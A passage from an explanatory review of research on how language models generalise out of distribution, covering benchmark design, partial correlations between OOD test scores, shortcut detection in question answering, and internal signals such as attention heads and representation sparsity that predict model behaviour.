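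To replace such tests, Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS. It covers five tasks, each with one large, varied training set and three OOD test sets from different sources. When choosing the test sets, they preferred candidates on which accuracy fell most. This rules out easy tests, but difficulty alone doesn't make a test informative.

They also compared ID and OOD scores across models of different sizes and amounts of training. In sentiment analysis, OOD scores rose in a straight line with ID scores. In question answering, they rose slowly at first and then faster. On one pair of datasets for logical inference, they fell at first and then rose. An ID score can therefore help predict an OOD score, but researchers must measure the relationship separately for each pair of datasets.

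### What one OOD score reveals about another

Two OOD scores may rise together only because both depend on the ID score. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) removed this effect in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* to test whether a model that does unexpectedly well for its ID score on one OOD test also does so on others.

They saved each model at intervals during fine-tuning and measured every saved version on one ID test and seven OOD tests. For each OOD test d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. The residual is the part of the score that the prediction misses:

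e_d = s_d − f_d(s_ID)

where s_d is the actual score on test d. The partial correlation between two tests is the ordinary correlation between their residuals.

Suppose a researcher saves four versions of a model. The best prediction for test A is the in-distribution (ID) score minus 10, and the best prediction for test B is the ID score minus 20.

| ID score | Test A | Predicted | Residual | Test B | Predicted | Residual |
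|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 90 | 82 | 80 | +2 | 68 | 70 | −2 |

The scores on A and B have an ordinary correlation of 0.94. But whenever the model does better than predicted on A, it does worse than predicted on B, so the partial correlation is −1.

All the real tests were for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned three families of open models (OPT, OLMo 2 and SmolLM) on 128 examples from either MNLI, which covers ten genres, or SNLI, which is based on image captions. They then tested OOD performance on the other dataset and on six more. Three of the six, HANS, ANLI and PAWS, contain items designed to make shortcuts fail.

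No model did well on every test, and which model seemed to generalise better depended on the test. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 69.6% on PAWS but 60.7% on SciTail, a set based on science exams, where OPT scored 76.8%.

The table shows partial correlations for three pairs of tests after fine-tuning on MNLI. RTE is a general inference test.

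| Model | SciTail and RTE | RTE and PAWS | HANS and ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.93 | −0.99 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.74 | −0.93 | 0.78 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

For two of these pairs, the sign changes between sizes of the same model. It can also change with the fine-tuning data. In OLMo 2 7B, the correlation between SciTail and RTE was −0.93 after fine-tuning on MNLI but 0.53 after fine-tuning on SNLI. Boglioni and colleagues found no clear trend with model size, model family or fine-tuning data, and concluded that claims about generalisation need several OOD tests.

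The results are slightly more orderly than this suggests. HANS and ANLI had a positive partial correlation in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and fine-tuning set, perhaps because both were designed to defeat shortcuts. Some of the extreme negative correlations come from weak models. OLMo 2 13B scored only 61.2% on MNLI and about 54% on RTE and PAWS. When accuracy is this low, a drift towards answering "yes" could raise the score on one test and lower it on the other if the two tests have different shares of "yes" answers.

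SmolLM, the newest of the models, had positive correlations for all 21 pairs of tests after fine-tuning on MNLI. Boglioni and colleagues see this as a sign of more stable generalisation. But after fine-tuning on SNLI, nine of the 21 correlations were negative.

The fitted curves explained 62% of the variation in OOD scores on average, but some fits were much worse. Partial correlations tended to be higher where the fit was better (r = 0.4), so poor fits may have hidden some agreement between tests.

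A low partial correlation means that one OOD score does little to help predict another once the ID score is known. Scores can still help in choosing between models, since those with high ID scores usually did best on most of the tests. Other kinds of test may behave differently, given that Jagadeesh and colleagues' training raised scores on most of their 53 alignment tests together.

### Which tests reveal shortcuts

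Researchers often take a good OOD score as evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption for question answering, in which a model has to find the answer within a passage. All the models were trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One known shortcut is to choose a phrase that appears near words from the question. Another is to choose any name or date of the type the question asks for.

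To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split new SQuAD questions into those it could answer and those it couldn't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy. A model that scored 90% where the shortcut worked and 72% where it didn't would have a drop of 20%. They ranked the models by their average drop across five shortcuts, ranked them again by their score on each test, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

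τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 40 of them, τ = (40 − 5)/45 = 0.78. The last column of the table shows how much one model relied on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on each dataset instead of SQuAD.

| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Average drop when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
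| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three OOD tests tracked reliance on shortcuts slightly better than the ordinary ID test did, and two tracked it far worse. With so few models, the difference between a τ of 0.70 and one of 0.81 reflects the order of only a few pairs of models, but the fall to 0.25 and 0.09 is much larger. Even a test with a fairly high τ can rank the wrong model first. Choosing the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that depends 23% more on shortcuts.

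Shared shortcuts between the datasets are part of the explanation. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as the model trained on SQuAD did, and a shortcut that works on both the training and test data can raise the OOD score. But this can't fully explain the results, because TriviaQA was also the best test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that formatting matters more. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so scores on these datasets may mainly reflect how well a model handles those features.

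BOSS uses SearchQA as one of its three OOD tests for question answering, so a test can be difficult and unlike the training data but reveal little about known shortcuts. It might still expose other weaknesses, because Štefánik and colleagues considered only five shortcuts and measured them all on SQuAD.

### Distant tests, used once

Suppose a model is trained on Python and C++ examples to describe how programs will run. New Python programs would test it on programs like those in its training data. If the intended task covers all programming languages, a test entirely in Java would give stronger evidence that it generalises. By this reasoning, a test set should be as far from the training data as possible while still belonging to the task. Only the developer can decide what the task includes. If the task is limited to Python, the best test might be Python programs that differ greatly from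 the training examples in style and in what they do.

A failure on such a test is still hard to interpret because so much has changed. Boglioni and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on a single distant test, since success in Java may not predict success in Haskell.

Using a test repeatedly makes it less informative. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and keeps the one that scores highest on a set of 100 Java questions. That version will score about 79% on average, by luck alone, but will get only about 70% of new Java questions right. If the developer also adjusts the training in response to the scores, the model may become better at Java without becoming better at other languages. The Java test then serves as a validation set, the data developers use to choose settings. Developers can avoid this by reserving several distant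 tests and using each about once. That is hardly possible with a public benchmark, which anyone can run repeatedly.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

To test a model on a new distribution, researchers need examples from that distribution with known answers. If the model's internal activity on familiar data showed which rule it had learned, they could predict its behaviour before they had those examples.

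Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Valid training strings, such as `(()())`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested. Invalid ones, such as `))`, had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. The OOD strings, such as `))((`, had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

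Every model scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the OOD strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, judged each string by its first bracket. They couldn't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half the invalid ones. Changing only the random starting point or the order of the training data could alter OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

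Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads, which assign a weight to each token they draw on. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of each string. In the string ())), the third and fourth brackets break the nesting rule, because by then more brackets have closed than opened. Some heads separated such positions from the rest by giving them consistently higher or consistently lower weights. The researchers predicted that a model with a head that did this on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones.

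Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most OOD strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

Li and colleagues also tested how well they could predict which held-out models would follow the nesting rule. The table gives the AUROC values. "Training settings" means the number of layers, number of heads, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

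| Evidence | Held-out models with familiar settings | Held-out models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers already knew how models with the same settings behaved, the settings alone gave the best predictions. Evidence from the models' internals was more useful for new settings, where predictions from the settings alone were little better than chance.

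The heads didn't always help to produce the behaviour they predicted. To switch off the heads' attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head weight all tokens equally. Models with one type of nesting head then followed the nesting rule less often, but models with the more common type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the predicted behaviour less likely. This intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment on familiar data would have missed most of the effect.

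In a further experiment, 79 larger models turned statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Attention heads that gave extra weight to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models moved that verb, with an AUROC of 0.76. Switching off these heads' patterns changed almost nothing.

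In both experiments, the researchers knew the competing rules in advance and could compare many models trained in much the same way. Neither condition usually holds for a large released model. A model also may not use what its internal states encode, although Li and Webb found that internal representations of roles accompanied success on reversed roles. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models can encode a structure given in the prompt but still struggle to use it, and describes such representations as "largely inert".

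### Predicting individual errors

An average score can't show which of a model's answers are wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal activity to predict which answers were wrong, mainly for Llama 3 8B. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known account of how the model solves a task.

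For example, the model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Part of its internal activity encodes whether the answer is the first or second name. To check the model's answer to a new prompt, the researchers copy this activity into a run on an old prompt that the model got right, such as one about Maria and Jack. If the answer to the new prompt was its first name, the altered run should produce "Maria", even if the right answer to the old prompt was "Jack". They repeat this with k old prompts and calculate

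score = (number of runs with the expected output) / k

A low score suggests that the model isn't using its usual method on the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) and with a probe (a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from activity at the last token of the prompt). The table shows AUROC values for telling right answers from wrong ones after several kinds of change. The confidence values are for the best of four versions.

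| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who received the object? | names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall | different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

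Simulation did best in 8 of the study's 10 OOD comparisons. The probe results show that an internal signal can mislead researchers who check it only on familiar data. On the task with names, the probe's AUROC was 0.822 on familiar prompts but 0.444, worse than guessing, on reworded ones.

Simulation's main limitation is that someone has to know how the model solves the task. MMLU covers subjects from algebra to law, so Huang and colleagues could use only its multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The method also needs several extra runs of the model for every answer. The shifts were fairly mild. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with the foreign names and from 97% to 96% with the longer prompts.

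Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found that even heads that worked against the nesting rule predicted it. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues were predicting which rule a model had learned, and a head can indicate this if it is a by-product of learning the rule. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether a model had applied its usual method to a particular prompt, which requires examining the activity that carries out that method.

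### Sparser representations

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, propose an internal signal that requires no account of how the model solves a task. They examined the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model calculates its next token. This list is sparse if a few large numbers dominate it. One of their measures is the share of the total "energy" in the largest tenth of the numbers:

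E = (sum of squares of the largest 10%) / (sum of all squares)

If a list has ten equal numbers, E is 10%. If one number is 3 and the other nine are 1, E is 9/18, or 50%.

Jin and colleagues found sparser states on harder mathematics problems, on multiple-choice questions with more options, on prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, and on longer prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the correlation between sparsity and accuracy was −0.915.

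Despite the paper's title, most of these experiments vary difficulty rather than distance from the training data. A competition problem can be hard even if the training data contains many like it, and ten extra wrong options don't make a question's subject less familiar. The most direct evidence about distance comes from models that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial facts and rules. After 2,500 training steps, E in the largest model was 45.7% on memorised facts, 45.9% on new ID items and 46.2% on OOD items. The smaller models' states were also sparsest on OOD items, but they were not consistently sparser on new ID items than on memorised facts.

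These differences are very small. Random numbers from a normal distribution would already have a value of about 44%. Sparsity also changes during training. In the largest model, the share of energy in the top 5% of numbers rose from about 27.5% to 31.8%, then fell back to 27.8% while accuracy stayed high. An untrained model and a well-trained one can therefore have almost the same sparsity. This makes the measure more useful for comparing inputs to one model than for comparing models.

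The measure is also a weak guide to any single input. When prompts contradicted what a model had learned, E rose by only about one percentage point on average. Jin and colleagues still found it useful for choosing worked examples for the prompt that were about as difficult as the question. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for an established method, a difference of seven problems.
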